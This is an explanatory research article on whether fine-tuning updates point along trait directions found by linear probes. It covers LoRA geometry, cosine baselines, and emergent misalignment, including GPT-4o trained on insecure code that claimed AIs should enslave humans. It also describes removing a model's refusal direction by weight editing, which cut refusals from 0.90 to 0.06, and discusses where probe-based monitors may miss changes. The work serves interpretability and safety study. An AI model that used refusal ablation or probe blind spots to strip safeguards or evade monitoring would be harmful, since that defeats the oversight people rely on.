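# Do fine-tuning updates point along the trait directions that probes find?

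## Weight updates, trait directions and probe scores

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller dataset. This changes some or all of the model's weights, the numbers in the matrices that turn input text into output text. Developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it a skill or a style, but fine-tuning can also change what one might loosely call the model's character, such as how readily it complies with harmful requests or how much it flatters. Researchers often track such changes with a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores a trait from the model's activations (the vectors it computes on the way to each word). The score depends on a single direction in the space of activations, so one would expect fine-tuning that raises the score to change the weights along that direction.

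The measured overlap is often close to nothing. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, gives a clear case. Paul took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and made eight versions of it by training on pairs of answers with the preferences inverted, so that the harmful answer won. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions these versions complied 26.6% of the time on average, against 11.2% for versions with ordinary training. Probes on the activations identified which training objective a version had received, with perfect accuracy at every layer. Yet the largest cosine between any probe's direction and any leading direction of a weight update was about 0.098, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. (These probes separate training objectives, not a trait such as malice, so the case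 gives the shape of the puzzle without being a perfect instance of it.)

Paul says the near-orthogonality is expected because 28 layers of computation lie between a change in the weights and its effect on the activations. That is plausible, but how much it explains depends on which quantities one compares.

### What a fine-tune changes

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector that starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

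A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both read from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by multiplying their result by another matrix and adding the product back. The reading matrices are the attention block's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's input matrix. The writing matrices are the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) also counts the token embedding as a writing matrix.

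Probes usually take the residual stream as their input, and only the writing matrices have outputs in that space. An update to a reading matrix changes a query, a key, a value or the inside of an MLP, and it affects the stream only after passing through a writing matrix. Paul's fine-tunes changed only query and value matrices, so the output directions of those updates are in query and value space. Everything the fine-tunes added to the stream came through output matrices that training had not changed. This alone is reason to be careful with the figure of 0.098.

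The weight update itself is a subtraction. If $W_0$ is a matrix before fine-tuning and $W_{\text{ft}}$ the same matrix afterwards, then

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_0,$$

and for a given input $x$ the matrix now produces an extra output $\Delta W x$. Under full fine-tuning every weight in the model may change, and $\Delta W$ can be any matrix of the right shape.

Many fine-tunes use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze $W_0$ and train two thin matrices whose product is the update:

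$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (In practice they also multiply the product by a constant, $\alpha/r$.) $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. On GPT-3, where $d$ is as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two can suffice. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, and a rank-1 update to it trains 24,576 numbers.

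For any input $x$, a low-rank update adds $BAx$, which is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $B$. When $r = 1$, $B$ has only one column, so the update always adds a multiple of that column, and only the size and sign of the multiple depend on the input. If the updated matrix writes to the residual stream, one can compare that column directly with a trait direction. A full fine-tuning update can add a different direction for every input, so one has to choose a convention for what "the direction of the update" means.

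### How researchers find a trait direction, and what they do with it

The idea that a trait corresponds to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis, under which models represent many high-level concepts, from sentiment to truthfulness, as vectors in activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat it as a useful approximation without claiming that it holds for every concept, layer or model. Glass and colleagues mention a known exception, the days of the week, which models represent on a circle.

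One way to find a trait direction is to subtract averages. The researcher collects a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}^+$ that bring out the trait and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$ that do not, records the activations $h^{(l)}(x)$ at layer $l$, and computes

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^+} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^-} h^{(l)}(x).$$

Dividing $v^{(l)}$ by its length gives a unit vector $d^{(l)}$. Glass and colleagues take the activations at the last token of the user's turn. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) use the same subtraction on a model's answers, misaligned minus aligned, and call the result a persona direction.

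The other way is to train a probe. A logistic regression on the same activations learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for examples with the trait and low for the rest. The trait direction is then $w$, which can differ from the difference of means. Suppose activations vary a great deal along some direction for reasons mostly unrelated to the trait, such as prompt length. The difference of means includes any average gap between the two sets along that direction, whereas a trained probe tends to give the direction little weight because position along it predicts the class poorly. An update can therefore have a small cosine with one version of "the malice direction" and a larger one with the other.

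Once researchers have a direction, they can intervene on it. Steering adds it to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + d$, or subtracts it to suppress the trait. Ablation removes whatever component the activations have along it:

$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h).$$

Ostermann and colleagues treat steering as an alternative to fine-tuning that adapts a model by changing its activations instead of its weights. The distinction is not quite sharp, because ablating a direction $d$ is a linear operation that can be built into the weights. Replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - dd^\top W$ has the same effect as ablating $d$ from the stream at run time. Glass and colleagues did this with the refusal direction in five open models, using a partial version in two of them, and the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

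That edit is a weight update, $\Delta W = -dd^\top W$. Every column of it is a multiple of $d$, so it points exactly along the trait direction, and it changes behaviour a lot. This shows that a weight update along a trait direction can alter the trait, but not whether gradient descent produces such an update when it isn't given $d$.

### Update, drift and score

The standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

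$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, a probe has the weight vector $w = (1, 0)$, and fine-tuning shifts the average activation by $(1, 10)$. The dot product is 1 and the length of the shift is $\sqrt{101}$, about 10.05, so the cosine is roughly 0.10 and the angle about 84 degrees. Only about 1% of the squared length of the shift lies along the probe's direction. The probe's score still rises by 1, because the score, unlike the cosine, is not divided by the length of the shift. If malicious and ordinary texts typically score 1 apart, the probe will now label ordinary text as malicious.

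Discussions of such results often conflate three quantities. The *weight update* $\Delta W$ is a set of matrices that is fixed once training ends and can be inspected without running the model. The *activation drift* $\Delta$ is a vector, the mean activations of the fine-tuned model minus those of its parent on the same text. It depends on the layer and the text, and it includes both what the changed matrices add and what the unchanged ones produce from altered inputs. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rank-1 LoRA on insecure code, the drift had a length of about 88 and a component of 15.1 along their persona direction, a cosine of 0.17. The *change in the probe's score* is a single number, and its average over the same text is exactly $w \cdot \Delta$ because the constant $b$ cancels.

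When each model is scored on text it wrote itself, part of the rise in the score may come from the text. A model that has learned to give nastier answers processes its own nasty words, and a probe may score those words highly even when the unchanged parent model processes them.

One can compute the drift from both models and a text, and the change in score from the drift and the probe. Neither step can be reversed, because many updates could produce the same drift and many drifts would change the score by the same amount. For example, an update to a query matrix in an early layer might make an attention head attend to a different word of the prompt. The head's output matrix, which training never changed, might then write more of the trait direction into the residual stream. The drift could then align well with the probe even though no updated matrix does. So a statement that "the cosine is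 near zero" is incomplete unless it specifies both vectors. Paul's 0.098 is for a probe and a weight update, while Drake and Eberstadt's 0.17 is for a trait direction and a drift, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of the relevant experiments use emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broad misbehaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the later GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on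 the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Other datasets do have it, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey. Emergent misalignment is convenient for studying weight updates because narrow training data produce a broad change in character. However, studying the geometry of the updates requires open weights, and the effect of insecure code can be much weaker in open models. Drake and Eberstadt found broad misalignment in 3.4% of answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B after LoRA training, and in 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

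### Where researchers could disagree

One view is that fine-tuning changes a model's character by moving it along trait directions. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs support this, since the updates from insecure code lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. Another view is that training changes behaviour by other routes. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models and then fine-tuned them. Refusals returned to an average rate of 0.61 under supervised training, although fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the weight edit on average across their runs. A more sceptical view is that most cosine tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the cosine can be near zero both when the route is wholly indirect and when a direct push makes up a small share of a large update.

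## How to measure whether an update points along a direction

One can compare a trait direction with the activation drift or with the weight update. Comparing it with the drift gives a signed number that includes every effect of the fine-tune up to the layer where the drift is measured. Comparing it with the weight update isolates what the changed matrices can add, but gives no sign. The two tests can disagree, and both can easily give misleading results if one picks the wrong vectors.

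### Testing the drift

Let $d$ be the trait direction, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta$ the activation drift at the same layer. The activation test is

$$\cos(\Delta, d) = \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The cosine's numerator is the distance the average activation moved along the trait direction. Drake and Eberstadt prefer the cosine because the numerator also tends to grow when fine-tuning moves the activations a long way overall. Their rank-1 LoRA run moved the activations by 15.1 along the persona direction, and full fine-tuning on the same data moved them by −16.1. The total drift was about 1.75 times as long under full fine-tuning, so its cosine is only −0.10, against 0.17 for LoRA. The numerator is the number to use for checking whether a monitor's score crosses its threshold, and the cosine is the one for measuring how concentrated the change is along the direction.

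The choice of text affects the cosine somewhat. When Drake and Eberstadt used a different set of texts, the cosine changed from 0.11 to 0.14 for rank-32 LoRA and from −0.10 to −0.08 for full fine-tuning.

We have to look at the weights to tell whether any weight update points along $d$. A large cosine here does not show this, because the drift includes what unchanged matrices add.

### Testing the weights

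Take a matrix that writes to a residual stream of $n$ dimensions, and let $\Delta W$ be its update. The row vector $d^\top \Delta W$ holds, for each input dimension, how far the update pushes the output along $d$. The share of the update that lies along $d$ is then

$$s = \frac{\|d^\top \Delta W\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2},$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The share runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when every column of the update is a multiple of $d$, as in the edit with which Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

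The singular value decomposition shows what $s$ measures. It writes any matrix as a sum

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which the right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain from $v_i$ to $u_i$. All the $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1. A rank-$r$ LoRA update has at most $r$ terms. Substituting the sum into the definition of $s$ gives

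$$s = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \cos^2(u_i, d)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

so the share is an average of the squared cosines between $d$ and the output directions, with weights $\sigma_i^2$.

To judge whether a share is large, one needs its value for a direction that has nothing to do with the update. Suppose $d$ is a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 in any orthonormal basis, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/n$. One can choose a basis that contains the $u_i$, so each $\cos^2(u_i, d)$ averages $1/n$, and so does any weighted average of them. The expected share is therefore $1/n$ whatever the rank of the update, although the scatter around it does depend on the rank. Enrichment is the ratio of the measured share to this expectation:

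$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{s}{1/n} = n\,s.$$

As an example, suppose an update has two singular values, 3 and 1, and its output directions have cosines of 0.1 and 0.5 with $d$. The share is

$$s = \frac{9 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.25}{9 + 1} = 0.034.$$

Only 3.4% of the update lies along $d$. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions that is still about 139 times what chance would give.

Another measure of this update is its amplitude, the square root of the share. The amplitude is 0.18, about 12 times the chance level of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. Both "139 times chance" and "12 times chance" are correct, and papers differ in which they use. Drake and Eberstadt define their enrichment as the fold-increase of the update's projection over a random baseline, which seems to be an amplitude. If it is, their 3.7 for insecure code corresponds to a share about 13.5 times chance. If it is a share, the amplitude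 is only about 1.9 times chance.

Paul's statistic is the largest absolute cosine between the probe's direction and any leading output direction. It is also an amplitude, but it ignores the singular values. In the example above it would be 0.5, even though the output direction with that cosine accounts for only a tenth of the update's squared norm. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of layers and vectors compared, so a high value can overstate the alignment. Paul's maximum was low, which means that no single leading output direction came close to the probe's.

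For LoRA updates of rank above 1, cosines with the columns of $B$ have no fixed meaning, because many pairs of matrices have the same product $BA$. The share avoids this problem because it depends only on the product. To combine several matrices, adding up the numerators and the denominators separately is better than averaging the shares, since a plain average gives a matrix that barely changed as much weight as one that changed a lot.

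### Which singular vectors belong to the residual stream

The share above only makes sense for matrices that write to the residual stream. The fifth coordinate of a query vector, for example, has no particular relation to the fifth coordinate of the stream. If the two vectors have the same number of entries, software will still return a cosine without warning.

Paul's experiment on Llama-3.2-3B illustrates the problem. The model's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions. A layer's queries also have 3,072 entries, but its values have only 1,024 because several query heads share each value head. The cosine between a probe on the stream and an output direction of a value update is therefore undefined. The reported figure of 0.098 presumably comes from the query updates, where the cosine can be computed but can't be interpreted as alignment with the trait.

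When a matrix reads from the stream, the right singular vectors of its update lie in the same space as $d$, so one can use them in place of the left singular vectors and compute $\|\Delta W d\|^2 / \|\Delta W\|_F^2$. Current models normalise the stream and rescale each dimension before a reading matrix multiplies it, so $d$ needs the same rescaling first. A large value means something different for these matrices, as the table shows.

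| Updated matrix | Singular vectors to compare with $d$ | Meaning of a large share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, MLP output | Left | The update can write the trait direction into the stream |
| MLP input | Right | The MLP responds differently when the stream contains the trait direction |
| Query, key | Right | The trait direction now affects attention differently |
| Value | Right | A head copies different information when the stream contains the trait direction |

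For value matrices, we can also test the output side. If $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to one attention head, then $W_O\,\Delta W_V$ maps the stream to itself, and its left singular vectors can be compared with $d$. The chance level is no longer $1/n$, because even an unchanged $W_O$ may amplify some directions more than others. A fairer baseline is to put random updates of the same size through the same $W_O$. Nothing similar works for queries and keys, since they only affect how much attention each token receives.

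Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the corresponding split for the MLP. The MLPs of most current models have two input matrices, $W_g$ and $W_u$, and one output matrix, $W_d$. For an input $h$, let $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$. The MLP multiplies these entry by entry after applying a nonlinear function $\phi$ to $a_g$, which gives the inner activations $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$, and its output is $W_d m$. For small updates to all three matrices the output changes by approximately

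$$\Delta W_d\, m \;+\; W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u h)\big].$$

The term $\Delta W_d\, m$ is the output added by the change to the output matrix when the inner activations are the old ones, and the share $s$ applies to it directly. Everything in the brackets is multiplied by factors that depend on $h$ and passes through the old $W_d$. An update to an input matrix therefore has an output direction only for a given input.

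Adila and colleagues studied where steering can substitute for fine-tuning and concluded that steering an MLP's input cannot reproduce the $\Delta W_d\, m$ term. They also found that in a Llama model the MLP's output is only 40–70% as large in magnitude as the whole layer's output. This ratio compares activations, not fine-tuning changes, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a test confined to MLP matrices could miss much of the update.

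### Why the update needs real inputs

Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the product $u_i v_i^\top$ unchanged, so the sign of each singular vector is arbitrary. The formula uses squares so that the result doesn't depend on this choice. An update that pushes a model towards malice has the same share as its negative, which pushes the model away from malice, so the share isn't evidence that an update moves the model towards the trait.

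The share also treats all input directions alike. It equals the fraction of the update's squared output that would lie along $d$ if the inputs varied equally in every direction. But real activations have a large average and vary much more in some directions than others.

The earlier update with singular values 3 and 1 shows how much this can matter. Suppose a typical input has a component of 0.1 along $v_1$ and 2 along $v_2$. The update then adds $0.3\,u_1 + 2\,u_2$, which has a length of 2.02 and a component of 1.03 along $d$. The cosine is 0.51, whereas the amplitude implied by the share is 0.18. If the component along $v_2$ is −2 instead, the cosine is −0.48, so the same weights have the opposite effect on the trait.

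So one should also multiply $\Delta W$ by activations recorded from the parent model. Because the operation is linear, the average addition over a set of tokens is $\Delta W \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input to that matrix, and $d \cdot \Delta W \bar{x}$ is the signed amount that the update adds along the trait direction. Replacing $d$ with a probe's weight vector and summing over all the writing matrices up to the probe's layer gives the direct write, the part of the change in the probe's score that the updated weights add when they receive the old inputs. If some tokens get a positive push and others a negative one, the average can hide both. A version of the share that uses real inputs avoids this, at the cost of losing the sign again:

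$$s_C = \frac{d^\top \Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top d}{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top)},$$

with $C$ the average of $xx^\top$ over the recorded inputs and $\operatorname{tr}$ the sum of the diagonal entries.

Drake and Eberstadt used a test between the weight test and the activation test. They kept only the $R$ largest singular components of the full fine-tuning update from insecure code, measured the drift that this truncated update produced on a fixed set of texts, and took the cosine of the drift with the persona direction. The cosine was about −0.12 with one component, −0.08 with 32, and −0.08 with the whole update. This rules out the largest components pushing towards the persona while smaller ones cancel the push. However, the drift includes the responses of later layers, so the test doesn't show that the updated matrices themselves wrote against the persona direction.

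### Which vector to test

The trait direction $d$ can be defined in more than one way. A probe's weight vector $w$ can differ from the difference of means enough to change the result of a test.

The standard account of the problem comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from activation patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, while an activation pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a strong distractor such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$, where the −1 serves only to cancel the distractor.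 The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the signal is absent from the second channel.

They also give a case with two classes whose averages differ only in the first channel, by $(3, 0)$. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the optimal classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. The cosine between filter and pattern is 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

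For a single linear probe on activations $h$, Haufe and colleagues' theorem says that the pattern is

$$a \propto \operatorname{Cov}(h)\, w.$$

Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one dimension of the activations and the probe's score. $a$ and $w$ are guaranteed to point the same way if the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated, and the same is true of the residual stream.

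Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap between probes' weight vectors and their patterns in language models. They copied individual activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 probes, across 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, to predict which copied activations would produce the right answer. The median cosine between weight vector and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99 in both.

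The 0.99 is expected. A linear discriminant classifier sets $w$ to the inverse of the within-class covariance times the difference of means, so multiplying $w$ by the total covariance gives an exact multiple of the difference of means. Logistic regression behaves similarly when the classes are roughly bell-shaped. The 0.30 and 0.23 depend more on the setting. These probes predict whether an activation helps with a reasoning problem, which is not a safety trait, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. The probes still predicted reasonably well, ranking a successful transplant above a failed one 84% and 80% of the time on average at each model's main layer.

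This limits how large a value one can expect from a test against $w$. If a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B added only the difference between the classes to the stream, the update's cosine with a typical weight vector of this kind would be about 0.30, and its share about 0.09. A researcher who expected a value near 1 would wrongly conclude that most of the update was unrelated to the trait.

Weight vectors are also less stable than patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weight vectors, and 0.99 for the patterns. Many researchers also standardise the activations before training a probe, so the weights refer to the standardised coordinates. One then has to divide each weight by the standard deviation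 of its dimension before comparing the vector with anything in the model.

The right vector depends on the question. $w$ is the only correct choice for explaining why a particular probe's score rose, since the change in the score is $w \cdot \Delta$. To test whether the update writes the trait in the form it normally takes in the activations, one should use the pattern or the difference of means. Testing whether the update pushes on something that affects behaviour requires evidence from steering that the direction does so.

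Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions found by logistic regression with directions found by difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was the better detector on unfamiliar data, but difference of means steered better. They measured steering mainly by how far it moved the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, on a scale where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. At the highest strength on unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, difference of means moved this judgement by 1.34 and logistic regression by 0.32. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, though Bajwa and Poesio suspect their data, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mostly in the last word and averaging over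 all the words diluted the difference. In most conditions, steering barely changed the ratings of the text the model wrote, so a direction that steers by their main measure may not control behaviour.

Sycophancy was also easiest to detect at layer 19 of 32, while steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10. One should test a layer-19 probe's weight vector against the writing matrices of every layer up to that point, because the stream carries their additions forward. To test whether an update at layer 8 writes a direction that is effective there, one needs a direction estimated at layer 8.

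### Controls

The expected share of $1/n$ assumes a direction drawn evenly from the whole space, which is a lenient baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two vectors estimated from them can have a sizeable cosine without sharing anything specific. Drake and Eberstadt's misalignment directions from financial and from sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening (a change of coordinates that makes the activations vary equally in all directions) and 0.04 after. An update could similarly exceed the expected share along a trait direction just because both have large components in the high-variance directions. It therefore makes sense to compare $d$ with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations, and with a direction for an unrelated property, such as sentiment, which Drake and Eberstadt used in some of their tests.

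A matched benign fine-tune, with the same recipe but harmless data, shows how much of an update's alignment with a direction comes from fine-tuning itself. Drake and Eberstadt also measured drift along the line between the base model and its instruction-tuned version. All four fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base model, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether the code was insecure or secure and whether the method was LoRA or full fine-tuning. Without the secure-code models, this drift could easily have been mistaken for a very strong effect of the insecure code. The weight test needs this control as well, since LoRA on secure code had an enrichment of 1.7 along the persona direction.

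Training with several random seeds helps separate the effect of the training data from variation between runs. In Drake and Eberstadt's first full fine-tuning runs, insecure code moved the model further from the persona than secure code did, by 0.05 in cosine. Over four seeds the average gap was 0.008, with a spread of 0.032, so the apparent effect of the insecure code disappeared. Resampling the texts would not have revealed this, because resampling responses from one trained model leaves out the variation between runs. For the same reason, their bootstrap intervals for the cosines between misalignment directions were only a few thousandths wide.

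Finally, the direction should come from checkpoints other than the one being tested. If a researcher estimates $d$ from the fine-tuned model's own answers, $d$ can include whatever the fine-tuning added to its misaligned answers, which automatically makes the update point partly along $d$. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that they estimated their persona direction from the same insecure-code LoRA models whose drift they compare with it, though it is an outside estimate for the secure-code and full fine-tuning models. Using an outside direction lowers the measured alignment a little. Their estimates of the insecure-code direction from different seeds had pairwise cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so an update exactly along one seed's direction would have a cosine of about 0.8 with another's, and a share of about 0.64.

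## What a cosine near zero does and does not show

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost always have a cosine near zero. An update unrelated to the trait would therefore usually produce a cosine near zero, but an update that matters for the trait can too, for instance if one of the vectors is noisy or the two vectors use different coordinates.

### Cosines between random directions

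Let $d$ be a fixed unit vector in $n$ dimensions and $u$ a random one. If we choose coordinates so that $d$ is the first axis, the cosine between them is $u$'s first coordinate, $u_1$. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. Its square averages $1/n$, as in the calculation of the expected share, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

To get the whole distribution, draw $n$ independent numbers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ from a standard normal distribution and set $u = g/\|g\|$, which makes every direction equally likely. For large $n$ the length $\|g\|$ is very close to $\sqrt{n}$, so $u_1 \approx g_1/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is thus roughly normal, and its mean absolute value is

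$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos(u, d)| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the density of the angle $\theta$ is exactly proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{n-2}$, and that the normal approximation is already close in five dimensions.

In a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.018 and a mean absolute value of 0.014, and 95% of such cosines fall between −0.035 and 0.035. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016.

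The relevant $n$ is the dimension of the space that contains both vectors, which isn't always the residual stream. When researchers compare two entire weight updates, every weight is a dimension. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares the updates from two ways of training a model on an arithmetic game. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, while evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score better. The cosine between the two updates was 0.00008 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B. These models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the standard deviation expected by chance is about 0.000017, and the cosines are roughly four and six standard deviations above zero. In a residual stream, a cosine of 0.0001 would be indistinguishable from zero.

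A cosine above chance is weak evidence, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) computed the gradient of a misalignment margin in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The margin is how much more probability the model gives to a set of misaligned answers than to aligned answers of the same length. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.019 with this gradient, compared with 0.0000029 for a random direction. But a step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.023, and a control that kept the insecure code but destroyed its relation to the prompts had a cosine of 0.032. Apparently a step on almost any real text has a much higher cosine with this gradient than a random direction does, so the comparison with a random direction doesn't show that insecure code is special.

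Nadaf also measured the total weight updates of three models that training on bad advice had made broadly misaligned. Their cosines with the gradient were five to seven times smaller than the cosine for the first step on insecure code, and smaller than the cosine for the step on harmless chat. A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the starting weights, so a low cosine with it is weak evidence of where a long training run ends up.

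Overlap between subspaces also needs its own baseline. Nadaf estimated four persona directions for each of four topics by running the model on identical text attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120, but the corresponding subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801.

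### The largest of many cosines

If a researcher computes thousands of cosines and reports the largest, the baseline has to be the largest of equally many random cosines. For $m$ independent random cosines in $n$ dimensions, the largest absolute value is typically a little below $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$. It grows slowly with $m$, but when $m$ is in the thousands, it is several times the average absolute value.

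Cai and colleagues derive a separate law for the closest pair among many random vectors. For 1,000 vectors in 3,072 dimensions, it implies that the largest cosine among the half million pairs is usually about 0.085, six times the mean absolute cosine of 0.014. So 0.014 is a suitable baseline for a mean absolute cosine, but a maximum needs a much higher one.

### Paul's near-orthogonality result

Paul reports a low cosine between updates and probe directions, which looks like strong evidence that the two are unrelated. The experiment used 38 adapters (sets of LoRA updates) for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary supervised training, eight from inverted preferences about harmlessness, and six from inverted preferences about helpfulness. Paul made another ten without training, by inserting differences between activations directly into the LoRA matrices. The remaining four were kept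 from a pilot study. All 38 had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices in all 28 layers.

The weights contained a lot of information about the training. A classifier using the updates' singular values and singular vectors perfectly separated every pair of categories it was tried on. The leading principal component of the preference-trained updates perfectly separated inverted harmlessness from inverted helpfulness, and it barely correlated with the number of training steps (−0.056). But the test sets held only two to five adapters per category, so perfect separation is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger study. Features of the query updates alone were no better than guessing at telling the two kinds of inverted preferences apart. Features of the value updates scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.

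Paul reports a "mean alignment ratio" of 0.015 alongside the maximum cosine of 0.098, and concludes that inspecting weights and probing activations are geometrically independent methods and are therefore unlikely to share blind spots.

If Paul used all eight output directions of every query update, there were 28 × 8 × 38 = 8,512 cosines. The largest of that many independent random cosines in 3,072 dimensions would be about 0.07. The reported maximum of 0.098 is higher, at 5.4 standard deviations from zero, but this isn't evidence of alignment. Two vectors that both put much of their length on the same few coordinates can exceed the chance level even if they have nothing else in common.

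The 0.015 is harder to judge because the paper doesn't define the ratio. If it is a plain average of absolute cosines, chance would give 0.014, which nearly matches. If it averages the largest of eight cosines in each layer, chance would give about 0.032, and 0.015 would be strangely low. If it averages squared cosines, chance would give 0.0003, and 0.015 would be 46 times that.

A better baseline would not rescue the test, because the output directions of query and value updates don't lie in the residual stream, where the probes do. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, use a symmetry of attention that makes the consequence clear. A head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so one can apply the same rotation $R$ to both without changing anything:

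$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k.$$

Similarly, one can rotate a head's values and undo the rotation in its output matrix. Neither change affects the residual stream, so every probe on it stays the same. But an output direction $u$ of the query update becomes $Ru$, which changes its cosine with the probe.

As an invented example, take a head with two dimensions in which the update's output direction is $(1, 0)$ and the probe's weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine is 0.6. After a rotation by 90 degrees the output direction is $(0, 1)$ and the cosine is 0.8, and other rotations give any value from −1 to 1. The model computes exactly the same function in every case, so the cosine reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. (Llama models encode word positions by rotating pairs of coordinates in queries and keys, so for queries only rotations within those pairs are free. That is still enough to change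 the cosine.)

Even in the right space, there are reasons to expect a low cosine. Paul's probes separate training objectives from one another, while each update records the difference from the original model. Anything the objectives have in common is therefore part of the updates but doesn't help the probes tell them apart. When a probe separates its classes perfectly, many other weight vectors would too, and the one that training finds depends partly on how strongly it penalises large weights. Paul also compares each probe only with the update in the same layer, not with those in earlier layers.

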